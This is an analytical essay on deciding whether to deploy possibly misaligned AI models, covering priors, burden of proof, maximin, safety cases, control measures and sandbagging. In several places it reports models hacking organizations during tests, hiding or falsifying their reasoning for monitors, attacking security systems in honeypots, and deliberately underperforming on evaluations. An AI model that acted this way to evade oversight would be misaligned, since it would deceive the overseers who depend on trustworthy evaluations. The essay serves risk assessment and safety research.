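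The trouble returns when nobody can observe the outcome directly. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, consider a medical test for a disease whose prevalence is unknown. They prove that if the test can err in both directions, even with a tiny probability, the range of probabilities that the next patient is ill still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of results. The set still includes priors on which almost everyone is ill, and someone with such a prior can explain a long run of negative results as errors. In the standard version, the upper limit falls below 1 only after a result that an ill patient could not produce. Evaluators of AI models are in a similar position, because they can't observe misalignment directly either, and it's hard to think of a behavioural test that a misaligned model could never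 pass.

### Capping the prior

The developer therefore has to assume something stronger, such as a cap on the prior probability of misalignment. If the highest prior in the set is 0.9, one passed test lowers the upper limit to about 0.74, and five independent passes lower it to about 0.027. This cap is still a very pessimistic starting point, since it allows for a model that is nine times as likely to be misaligned as aligned.

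A cap combined with measured values of s also separates deployments A, B and C again. With τ = 0.001 and s = 0.01 for A, the developer may deploy A once p is at most 0.1, which takes four passes. B needs six passes and C needs eight. All three are refused at first, but enough passes can change the verdict, and the more dangerous deployments need more of them.

A cap is not always enough. In the coin example, suppose we require the initial probability of heads to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that for any value in that range and any sequence of flips, some permitted prior will end up at exactly that value. This is possible because a prior can start at a moderate probability and still barely change with evidence. A person might treat the coin as though they had already seen it land heads in 899,000 of a million flips. After 1,000 real flips with 500 heads, their probability of heads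 would fall only from 0.899 to 0.8986.

For the developer, the equivalent is uncertainty about how well a misaligned model can hide. The calculation with the cap treated the 30% pass rate as known. If the developer thinks misaligned models may pass 95% of the time, and again considers the worst combination, the set includes a prior of 0.9 that no pass can lower, so the upper limit stays at 0.9. A developer who wants to learn from tests must limit pessimism about the tests as well as about the model.

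### The burden-of-proof reply

Defenders of the worst-case assumption can reply that it is a burden of proof, and that the argument so far mistakes it for a belief. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent, but the judge doesn't assign innocence a probability of 1 and then ignore the evidence. The presumption settles who has to produce evidence and what happens if they don't. On this reading, the formula uses p = 1 until the developer's tests justify replacing it. The 2023 heuristic from Shevlane and colleagues works in roughly this way.

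Several policy proposals put the burden of proof on developers without claiming that catastrophe is certain. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers to show regulators that risks are below set thresholds, as in nuclear power and aviation. They give 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit on the probability of AI systems escaping human control. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. It objects that policies letting developers scale up models until someone finds a dangerous capability reverse the burden of proof.

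The reply fully answers the objection from Cromwell's rule, because a developer can hold a default verdict with an open mind and abandon it without contradiction if the evidence is good enough. The reply does less to solve the other two problems. Calling the assumption a burden of proof doesn't make a test any better at catching a model that hides its aims, and it doesn't settle which prior a regulator should use when weighing the results.

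In practice, the developer also can't collect the evidence that would meet its burden of proof, because s = 1 rules out testing as well as deployment. The problem is worse when the rule applies before training, because there is no model to test yet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes requiring a safety case at each of a series of thresholds. It accepts that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before anyone can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

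A new model that goes beyond the tested range is untested again, however well its predecessor did. Suppose the rule sets p back to 0.9 for each new generation, with s = 1 outside the laboratory. Eight independent passes at the old rates would bring p below 0.001, so the developer could clear each generation with the same amount of testing. But a more capable model may also be better at recognizing tests and hiding its aims. If misaligned models of the new generation pass 90% of the time, the developer needs 169 independent passes to reach the same threshold. If they pass 95% of the time, as often as aligned models do, no number of passes is enough.

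More importantly, *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Requiring developers to show it therefore has the same effect as a prohibition, at least until somebody finds out how. Defenders of the requirement may accept this and argue that developers have plenty of money and every reason to pay for the missing science. But they should then acknowledge that they are defending a prohibition of uncertain length.

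### What would make the burden dischargeable

A developer can meet the burden only if some possible evidence would be enough, and whoever sets the rule should be able to describe that evidence before the tests begin. Otherwise a sceptic can answer each pass by saying that a cleverer model would have passed too. The rule needs a starting value of p below 1 and a defensible upper limit on how often a misaligned model would pass. Those two numbers determine how much evidence would be enough, and people can debate them openly.

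Wasil and colleagues suggest testing the evaluators' tools, which could provide the limit on the pass rate. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions honestly and others to follow them only when someone is watching, then select situations in which both kinds behave identically. Evaluators would have to identify the deceptive models from evidence about their internal workings. The test could include 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and the researchers would repeat it in different settings. This addresses the case in which behaviour gives L = 1. If a tool flagged 80% of the deceptive models and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones, a model that it didn't flag would have L = 0.2/0.95, which would lower the floor of 0.022 in the earlier example to about 0.005. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which research on models' internal mechanisms had meaningfully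 strengthened an argument for safety.

The rule must also accept an estimate of s below 1 for the test environment, so that evaluators can run the model. Access could then grow in steps, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety, and predicts that this approach will encourage phased releases. Each phase would have to be safe enough on the evidence already available, and would produce some of the evidence for the next.

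Finally, the rule has to let some evidence carry over from older models. The examination above estimates error rates on existing models, and a developer who applies the tool to a new model assumes that those rates still hold approximately. A cautious rule can give the old error rates less weight the more the new model differs from the tested ones. But if it ignored them altogether, the developer would have no basis for interpreting a test of the new model and so couldn't prove anything about it.

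## The case for accepting prohibition, and what withholding costs

A ban on untested models isn't obviously absurd, so an argument that leads to one doesn't thereby prove its own premises wrong. People could go on using every model that evaluators already understand, and a nuclear regulator who can't tell whether a new kind of reactor is safe doesn't license it. The problem with assuming p = s = 1 is that it treats all models alike and ignores evidence. Several people have defended something close to prohibition without making either mistake.

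### Tests that are unsafe or uninformative

One such defence is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, published in *Science* in 2024. It concerns long-term planning agents, which choose the actions they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. If developers use reinforcement learning to train such an agent to collect as much reward as possible, the people running it can always withhold the reward. A sufficiently capable agent could work out, without being hostile, that it would get more reward by taking that power away from them.

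Testing whether an agent would escape human control is either unsafe or uninformative if the agent plans better than its evaluators. If they give it a real opportunity to escape, it may take it. If they give it a fake one, it may recognize the test and behave well until a real opportunity comes along. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. The ban has to apply before an agent exists, so they also want strict controls on the resources used to make one, such as large amounts of computing power. The ban would not cover weaker agents or systems that don't plan over long periods.

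This argument gives reasons to expect a high p and a high s, namely the agent's interest in securing its reward and its skill at planning. It also allows developers to avoid the ban by building a different kind of system, whereas assuming p = s = 1 rules out every design.

The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, though. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several tests that went wrong in 2026. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a mistake in the test configuration let it reach the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. These tests were unsafe but informative. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a more capable agent would have waited for a better moment. That may be true, but then much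 depends on where "sufficiently capable" begins, because tests remain informative until agents reach that point and mislead evaluators afterwards. Regulators would have to guess where that point lies and leave a margin for error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say everyone will die if developers use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims directly, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect its aims to differ from the ones the developers wanted. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they argue that after the first serious failure here, the AI would have taken control and wouldn't let anyone switch it off and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares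 call for an international agreement to halt development.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of catastrophe as above 95%, which in practice is close to R = 1. But unlike a stipulated value, this estimate rests on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about how people make AI, so someone who finds a flaw in the argument has a reason to lower the estimate.

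Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the policy more modestly. In a 2026 statement that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes, the institute calls extinction from AI "a live possibility" and wants development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". This position doesn't require catastrophe to be certain, and it includes a condition for ending the ban. It is less clear whether that condition could ever be met. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations can't generally certify a system's alignment over an unlimited range of situations. The ban is permanent if "solved" means having such a certificate, but if it means having good enough evidence about a particular system in a particular use, the ban could end for some systems long before others.

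### The least bad worst case

People who don't trust any estimate of p can defend prohibition with maximin, a rule for choosing between options by looking only at their worst outcomes. The developer should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here is an invented example:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | −1,000 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The worst result of deploying is −1,000 and the worst result of withholding is 0, so maximin requires withholding, however unlikely the catastrophe is. Someone who weighted the outcomes by their probabilities would deploy if R were below about 0.0099. On the best estimates used earlier, they would deploy A (0.00001) and B (0.0005) but not C (0.02).

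Maximin is unworkable as a rule for everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that it would stop someone in New York from flying to Chicago for a much better job, because the plane might crash. Its defenders therefore limit it to certain cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner takes three conditions from John Rawls. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives must have outcomes they couldn't accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out far-fetched disasters.

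An untested model only partly meets the first condition. Estimates of p may well be unreliable, but evaluators can often say something useful about s, especially for a model like A, which has few tools.

The second condition is the most doubtful. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also mentioned that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A patient waiting for such a cure cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. A ban on untested models gives up only what those models could add to the tested ones, but that may be a lot. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

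The third condition looks easier to meet, because deployment can plausibly lead to an outcome nobody could accept. But maximin helps only if withholding can't also lead to such an outcome, and several people argue that it can.

Gardiner's condition that the threat be realistic distinguishes between the deployments. It's realistic to worry that a model far beyond any tested one could do enormous damage with broad access, but not on a sealed computer whose output nobody reads. To apply the condition, the developer has to find out what the model could do with its access, and can't simply set s = 1. Used with care, maximin supports withholding C much more than withholding A.

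### What a cautious planner would tolerate

Growiec and Prettner show how ordinary estimates can also lead close to prohibition. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With it, in their simplest scenario, either the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once, or consumption grows much faster, by 30% a year in their main example. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

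Let P be the probability of extinction, W₀ the total welfare without the AI and W₁ the total welfare if the AI turns out well. Extinction counts as zero, so the planner should go ahead if (1 − P)W₁ is at least W₀. The highest tolerable risk is therefore

P = 1 − W₀/W₁

This depends on how much better off people are when they become richer. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, C, in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and use a standard formula with a parameter θ for risk aversion. They regard θ = 1.5 as realistic, which makes utility equal to 2(1 − 1/√C). Utility then never reaches 2, however rich people get. With these assumptions the planner tolerates a risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the detailed results and the later discussion both have 0.28%.)

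The answer is very sensitive to θ, as Growiec and Prettner emphasize, and also to how rich people already are. Their formulas give their results if people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. If survival costs a dollar a day, that is about $17 million a year each. The last column shows the tolerable risk recalculated for people who consume 50 times what they need, or about $18,000 a year.

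| θ | Tolerable risk in the paper | Tolerable risk at 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

At 47,000 times subsistence and θ = 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so the planner has very little left to gain and should reject almost any risk. At 50 times subsistence they have 86%, which leaves more to gain. In effect, the published calculation relies on the condition that people care little about further gains, which was the doubtful condition in the argument from maximin.

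The calculation still supports a form of prohibition. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should refuse at θ = 1.5, whether the limit is 0.28% or 8.8%, without assuming that anything is certain. For someone less worried, the choice of limit matters. Growiec and Prettner also quote an estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, which is above the first limit and far below the second.

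Unlike the rule that sets p = s = 1, this one responds to evidence. Suppose the 10% is a prior probability of misalignment and misalignment means extinction, as in Growiec and Prettner's scenario. At the pass rates used earlier (30% for misaligned models, 95% for aligned ones), one pass brings the risk below 8.8% and four independent passes bring it below 0.28%. But if a fifth of the misaligned models hide perfectly, the risk again levels off at about 2%. The stricter planner then has to refuse until there is a better test, while the more lenient one can go ahead.

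The planner also chooses only between now and never, with no option to wait. With θ = 1.5 and consumption at 50 times subsistence, waiting a year forgoes about 0.3% of the welfare that a safe AI would bring. So the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a third of a percentage point. With the consumption level behind the published figures, a reduction of about a hundredth of a point is enough. If people use the delay to make AI safer, the case for waiting depends much less on these assumptions than the case for giving up the technology does.

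A planner who is willing to gamble should still want to reduce the risk. At θ = 1, the paper's planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than go without transformative AI. That planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of extinction. At 50 times subsistence, the planner would still give up about 75%.

### Whether caution also forbids withholding

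In Growiec and Prettner's main calculation, a world without transformative AI carries no risk of extinction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticized people who look at only one side of a decision in this way. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle, one that forbids anything with a possible risk of serious harm, forbids every option. For example, it would forbid a regulator both from approving a new drug, because the side effects might harm patients, and from withholding it, because other patients might die without the treatment.

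The test R ≤ τ applies only to deployment, so it doesn't have this problem. The developer may always withhold the model. Sunstein's point still raises the question of whether it is fair to test only deployment if withholding a model could also end in catastrophe.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). On his account, a precautionary rule has to specify how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, to justify a precaution. Whoever uses the rule must then judge the precaution by the same standard. A ban is consistent if it doesn't create a danger that the rule would also forbid. Under a rule about catastrophes, the lost benefits of a withheld chatbot don't count against the ban, because they aren't catastrophic.

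Steel's reply works well for Cohen and colleagues because they describe how a particular kind of agent could escape human control, so critics of their ban would have to describe a comparably plausible route from the ban to a catastrophe. But the reply works badly for someone who sets p and s to 1 because nobody can rule the worst out. Nobody can rule out that a withheld model would have stopped a pandemic that kills billions of people, either, so withholding fails by the same standard of evidence and Sunstein's objection applies in full.

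### How withholding could end in catastrophe

The usual worry about withholding a model is that rivals will deploy first. According to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei thinks that American AI companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If he is right, one company that withholds a model delays similar models elsewhere by months at most.

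That alone isn't a reason to deploy. Suppose a developer is considering C, with R = 0.02, and there's a 90% chance that a rival will deploy a model with R = 0.05. If the developer withholds C, the risk is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. If it deploys C without affecting the rival, the combined risk rises to about 0.064, assuming the two risks are independent. Deploying C lowers the combined risk only if it makes the rival's model less dangerous or less likely to appear. If C's users could halve the danger from the rival, perhaps by repairing security holes before the rival's model found them, the combined risk would be about 0.042, slightly below the 0.045 from withholding C.

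So the argument from rivals depends on good estimates of how much the developer's own model would help defence. Someone who assumes that p = s = 1 can't use this argument, because defences would then never work and the developer's own model would be certain to cause a catastrophe.

Amodei fears more specifically that stopping would leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A dictatorship could plausibly use AI to make itself permanent, which would be a catastrophe by most definitions. But Amodei is assuming that the dictatorship could control its models. If untested models would escape from anyone who built them, building them first would give a dictatorship no lasting power. A country that stops alone faces this risk, which gives governments a reason to seek a ban that covers everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, though such a ban has to be enforceable, and a government that cheated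 would gain an advantage.

Withholding could also leave people without a defence against other dangers. Growiec and Prettner suggest that transformative AI might design vaccines or enforce nuclear disarmament, but add that it might also help someone design a pathogen. They cite Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, with about ten percentage points coming from AI. This leaves nearly seven points for everything else, or about 0.08% a year if spread evenly over 80 years. Even if an AI could remove all of that other risk, deploying one with a 2% chance of causing extinction would add as much risk as waiting 24 years. By this measure, a short delay adds little risk, but under a permanent ban the other risks go on accumulating, and over a century they could exceed the risk that the ban avoids.

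Finally, a ban might slow safety research, since researchers may need a very capable model to study how such a model hides its aims. This is a serious objection to banning tests, but a weaker one to banning deployment, because researchers could still study the model in isolation. Slower research would make a ban last longer, but it would lead to catastrophe only indirectly, if somebody broke the ban before the research was ready. A pause may even speed up the research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a delay in training to move dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to compliance, safety and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow.

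None of these routes leads from a short delay to a catastrophe comparable to the worst case of deploying C. The strongest involve a ban that lasts for decades or that only one side obeys.

### Prohibition and delay in late 2026

AI companies have already withheld particular models without accepting prohibition. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, its strongest at the time. The company was not slowing development broadly. It had just raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

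By 24 November, when Mills published her report on staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, the disagreement inside the companies had widened. Some of her sources thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. An intermediate proposal was to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only internally, perhaps selling products made with their help. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which is close to the worry behind Cohen and colleagues' dilemma. Her sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive version of it for the people monitoring them.

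Using models only internally would keep them away from criminals and careless customers, but a model that could escape its developer's control would still be running on the developer's computers. The company would also have capabilities that nobody else had. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

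Six days later Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, gives a model its basic abilities. According to WPXI, no particular incident prompted the decision, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

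Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that people can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His last reason is an estimate of the risk, and he concedes that evidence could overturn it. He and supporters of a ban could therefore agree about how to decide and disagree only about what the evidence shows.

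Amodei explains the estimate in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, so it's a mistake to treat it as fixed. That's a good objection to p = s = 1, which takes none of this into account. But careful work could lower the risk without lowering it enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that careful work is enough without arguing for it. Thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

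Other proposals come closer to prohibition. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions a plan by US senator Bernie Sanders to impose 20-year prison sentences on anyone who develops superintelligence. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Amodei wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. That would be a prohibition for any company that couldn't show the improvement, but only until it could.

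For now the decision stays with the companies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic had also told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, weeks before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. The post doesn't claim that the delay is made up, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but it objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. If a law along Amodei's lines left that judgement to the developer, the developer could lift its own ban whenever waiting became too expensive.

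## Assuming bad intent while measuring ability

A developer who doesn't want to stop, but doesn't trust any estimate of p, can keep p = 1 and measure s, much as Shevlane and colleagues proposed. R then equals s, so the condition for deployment becomes

s ≤ τ

The developer treats the model as an opponent and tries to show that it would lose. Since p is so pessimistic here, s should be an upper limit that the true value very probably doesn't exceed, rather than a middling guess.

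Deployments A, B and C all fail this test without better safeguards. The table compares the test's limit on s with the limit the developer would get by using the best estimate of p instead.

| Deployment | Current s | Highest s allowed on the best estimate of p | Highest s allowed with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Assuming p = 1 makes the limit on s stricter by a factor of 1/p, where p is the model's actual value. This factor is 20 for C and 1,000 for A, so the limit tightens most for the models least likely to attempt anything. But with this assumption, nobody has to work out what a model is disposed to do, and engineers can still get it approved by improving the safeguards.

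Showing that s is as low as 0.001 takes a lot of evidence. If expert attackers play the part of the model and all n of their independent attempts against the safeguards fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Confirming A's current value of 0.01 therefore takes about 300 failed attempts. Reaching 0.001 takes about 3,000, each as clever as anything the model could devise, which few teams could manage. Layering safeguards reduces the number of attempts needed. If 100 attempts fail against one safeguard and 100 more fail against another, each lets through at most about 0.03 of attacks, and together they let through at most about 0.0009, provided they fail independently. They might not, because a model that got past one safeguard could use its new access to switch off the other.

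It's easier if the developer can show that the model lacks a skill every attack needs, because then all the attempts fail for the same reason.

### How an inability argument works

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, which corresponds to an inability argument. It's also safe if the robber is in jail, which corresponds to AI control, where a developer supervises and restricts a model it doesn't trust. Both lower s, and neither depends on the robber's honesty.

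An inability argument has four main steps:

1. A red team, a group of people who think like attackers, lists the ways in which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted them.
2. The team designs safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Nobody wants to test whether a model can really break into a company's servers and steal another model, so the team might test whether it can spot flaws in a login system when given the relevant information.
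3. Developers try to draw out the model's full ability. Red team members do the tasks themselves, and developers train the model on these demonstrations. If it still fails, it probably can't do the tasks.
4. Developers leave a margin for error, because users may later find better tools or instructions for the model. Ideally, the model fails much easier versions of the dangerous task too.

Clymer and colleagues thought that such an argument could by itself bring the risk below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%, the same as τ here. They also expected the argument to stop working as models improved, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the red team's list.

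Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the method to scheming, which they define as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They split the probability of catastrophe into three factors:

P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it schemes)

The middle factor is about intentions, and they thought the science was too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on it. A developer who sets it to 1 still has two abilities to measure. If there's a 2% chance that the model can scheme, and a 5% chance that its scheming would end in catastrophe, the product is 0.001, and the developer reaches the threshold without claiming anything about the model's intentions. (A model that can't scheme might still try something openly, but Balesni and colleagues assume that people would easily catch it.)

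To estimate such probabilities, evaluators would map the abilities that a harmful plan requires and how they depend on one another, write and run tasks for each ability, and combine the results. Balesni and colleagues note that evaluators usually leave much of this implicit. They add that the estimate is meaningful only if the map includes every relevant ability, the tasks predict what the model does in real use, and the testers have come close to the model's best performance. In 2024 they thought researchers had yet to establish many of these assumptions with confidence.

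### An outside review

Google DeepMind later published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines that argument. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a basic understanding of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

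The reviewers doubted that harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both incidents took only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but they cite an estimate that the CrowdStrike failure cost at least $2 billion in the UK alone. The incidents show a route to severe harm that DeepMind's argument had left out, and that kind of gap makes an upper limit on s too low. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could do the same on purpose.

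The reviewers also found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They didn't publish probabilities because the inputs were too subjective. Weak support isn't enough for a developer who has to show that s is at most 0.001. Barrett and colleagues were looking for faults, and they weren't sure whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field.

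More recent work relies less on inability arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) covers a later safety case that reuses parts of DeepMind's argument but depends mostly on control measures and other safeguards. The paper finds that many of the objections would defeat an inability argument standing alone, and that there is a strong case for removing that part altogether. One objection is that the human scores used for comparison were so noisy that the comparison reversed on two of the five tasks. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues had expected inability arguments to dominate early safety cases and then fade as models acquired dangerous abilities.

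### When a developer can't rule out an ability

In practice, companies seldom try to prove that s is below a particular number. OpenAI sorts models into capability levels and attaches safeguards to each. The High level, which is below Critical, requires safeguards before deployment. If OpenAI can't confirm that a model belongs at the lower level, it may treat the model as having reached the higher one.

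OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it even if none looked important alone. Its tests also gave only a lower bound on what the model could do.

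The evidence was mixed. On ten very hard questions that required searching the biological literature, the agent answered four correctly, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. But outside experts found that the agent still made errors that could set someone with moderate experience back by months. OpenAI released the agent with the High safeguards and later did the same with GPT-5's reasoning model. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommended this approach to other developers.

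OpenAI didn't extend this caution to cybersecurity, where it left the agent below High and the agent's results were about the same as o3's. The biology classification concerned malicious users rather than a malicious model, but the reasoning has the same form. OpenAI assumed that somebody would attempt the harm and considered whether the model's abilities would be enough.

The concern about Astra in August 2026 was partly about the model's own behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical either by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turning them into working attacks without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. When OpenAI couldn't rule this out on 7 August, it moved work on Astra into isolated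 environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can trigger an interruption. It also stopped internal work that didn't yet meet the new standard.

Help Net Security reports that monitoring under these measures added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activities it covered, and that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation runs were still on hold in mid-August. But engineers could meet the conditions, and runs restarted as they did. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was a Critical model. Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence before acting, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker controls for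 more than three weeks.

### Why there are no levels for propensity

Cautious classification works for abilities partly because overestimating them does limited harm. If a developer puts a model one level too high, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards but can still use the model. The safeguards also make sense whatever the model's motives, since blocking a network connection stops both hostile and careless models. Developers can also sometimes settle whether a model has an ability, for example when it produces a working attack on a real browser.

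OpenAI also measured something close to propensity. It used honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, to see whether models stuck on a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI didn't use either result to assign a propensity level, and it's unclear what such a level would be.

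Propensities are hard to sort into levels, partly because they depend heavily on the situation. The 56% comes from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to write attacks and had switched off the cyber safeguards, and the company warns that the figure doesn't describe normal use. The same model might belong at a high level in that test and a low one in an office. Abilities depend on the situation too, but they have a rough order, since a model that can break into a hardened system can usually break into a weak one. Propensities have no obvious order of that kind. A model that takes forbidden shortcuts when stuck may be less likely to sabotage its developer than one that never takes them.

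A clean test result is also hard to classify. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that acts on only one in 10,000 good opportunities to do harm. Such a model has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 honeypots without attempting harm. If the developer moves the tested model up a level because it can't rule out this possibility, the same reasoning applies to a model that misbehaves more often but recognizes tests, and the developer has no clear place to stop before p = 1. Anthropic's risk reports use grades such as "low", but they apply them to the overall risk from misalignment, which also depends on s.

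It's also unclear what response a high propensity level would trigger. Developers could retrain the model, but otherwise the natural response is more isolation and monitoring, which work by lowering s. Under the rule s ≤ τ, the fall from 56% to zero has no effect on the decision. OpenAI didn't disregard Astra's better behaviour in this way, and treated it as one of several layers of protection.

### Models that hide their abilities

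A model with harmful aims has a reason to deliberately underperform in tests, or sandbag, because weak models get more freedom. Anyone who assumes that p = 1 should also expect the model to sandbag whenever it can, and should therefore trust its test results less as a measure of ability.

Training on demonstrations is the main defence against sandbagging. A model that has learned to solve a large sample of tasks will find it hard to fail similar ones convincingly. This works best for short questions. In a long task, each step the model takes can move it further from the situations in the demonstrations, and Balesni and colleagues consider it an open question whether an advanced model could use that to sandbag. The demonstrations may also teach a method that doesn't suit the model. If a model solves physics problems best by simulation but all the demonstrations use algebra, the training may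 make it look less able than it is.

Evaluators can also compare models of increasing size. If scores on dangerous tasks rise steadily and then drop for the largest model, that model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But some abilities appear suddenly, and sandbagging might be one of them.

The developer could instead argue that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, but the model might sandbag the tests of that ability too. Anthropic described this problem when it sketched possible safety cases for more advanced models. It called a lack of capability probably the "cleanest" argument for the safety of the models of the time. But it wrote that once a developer can't rule out that a model can undermine its own evaluations, there is a "recursive challenge", because the model could also sabotage the tests that would ordinarily detect the problem. Anthropic presented three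 ways of dealing with this and thought none fully succeeded.

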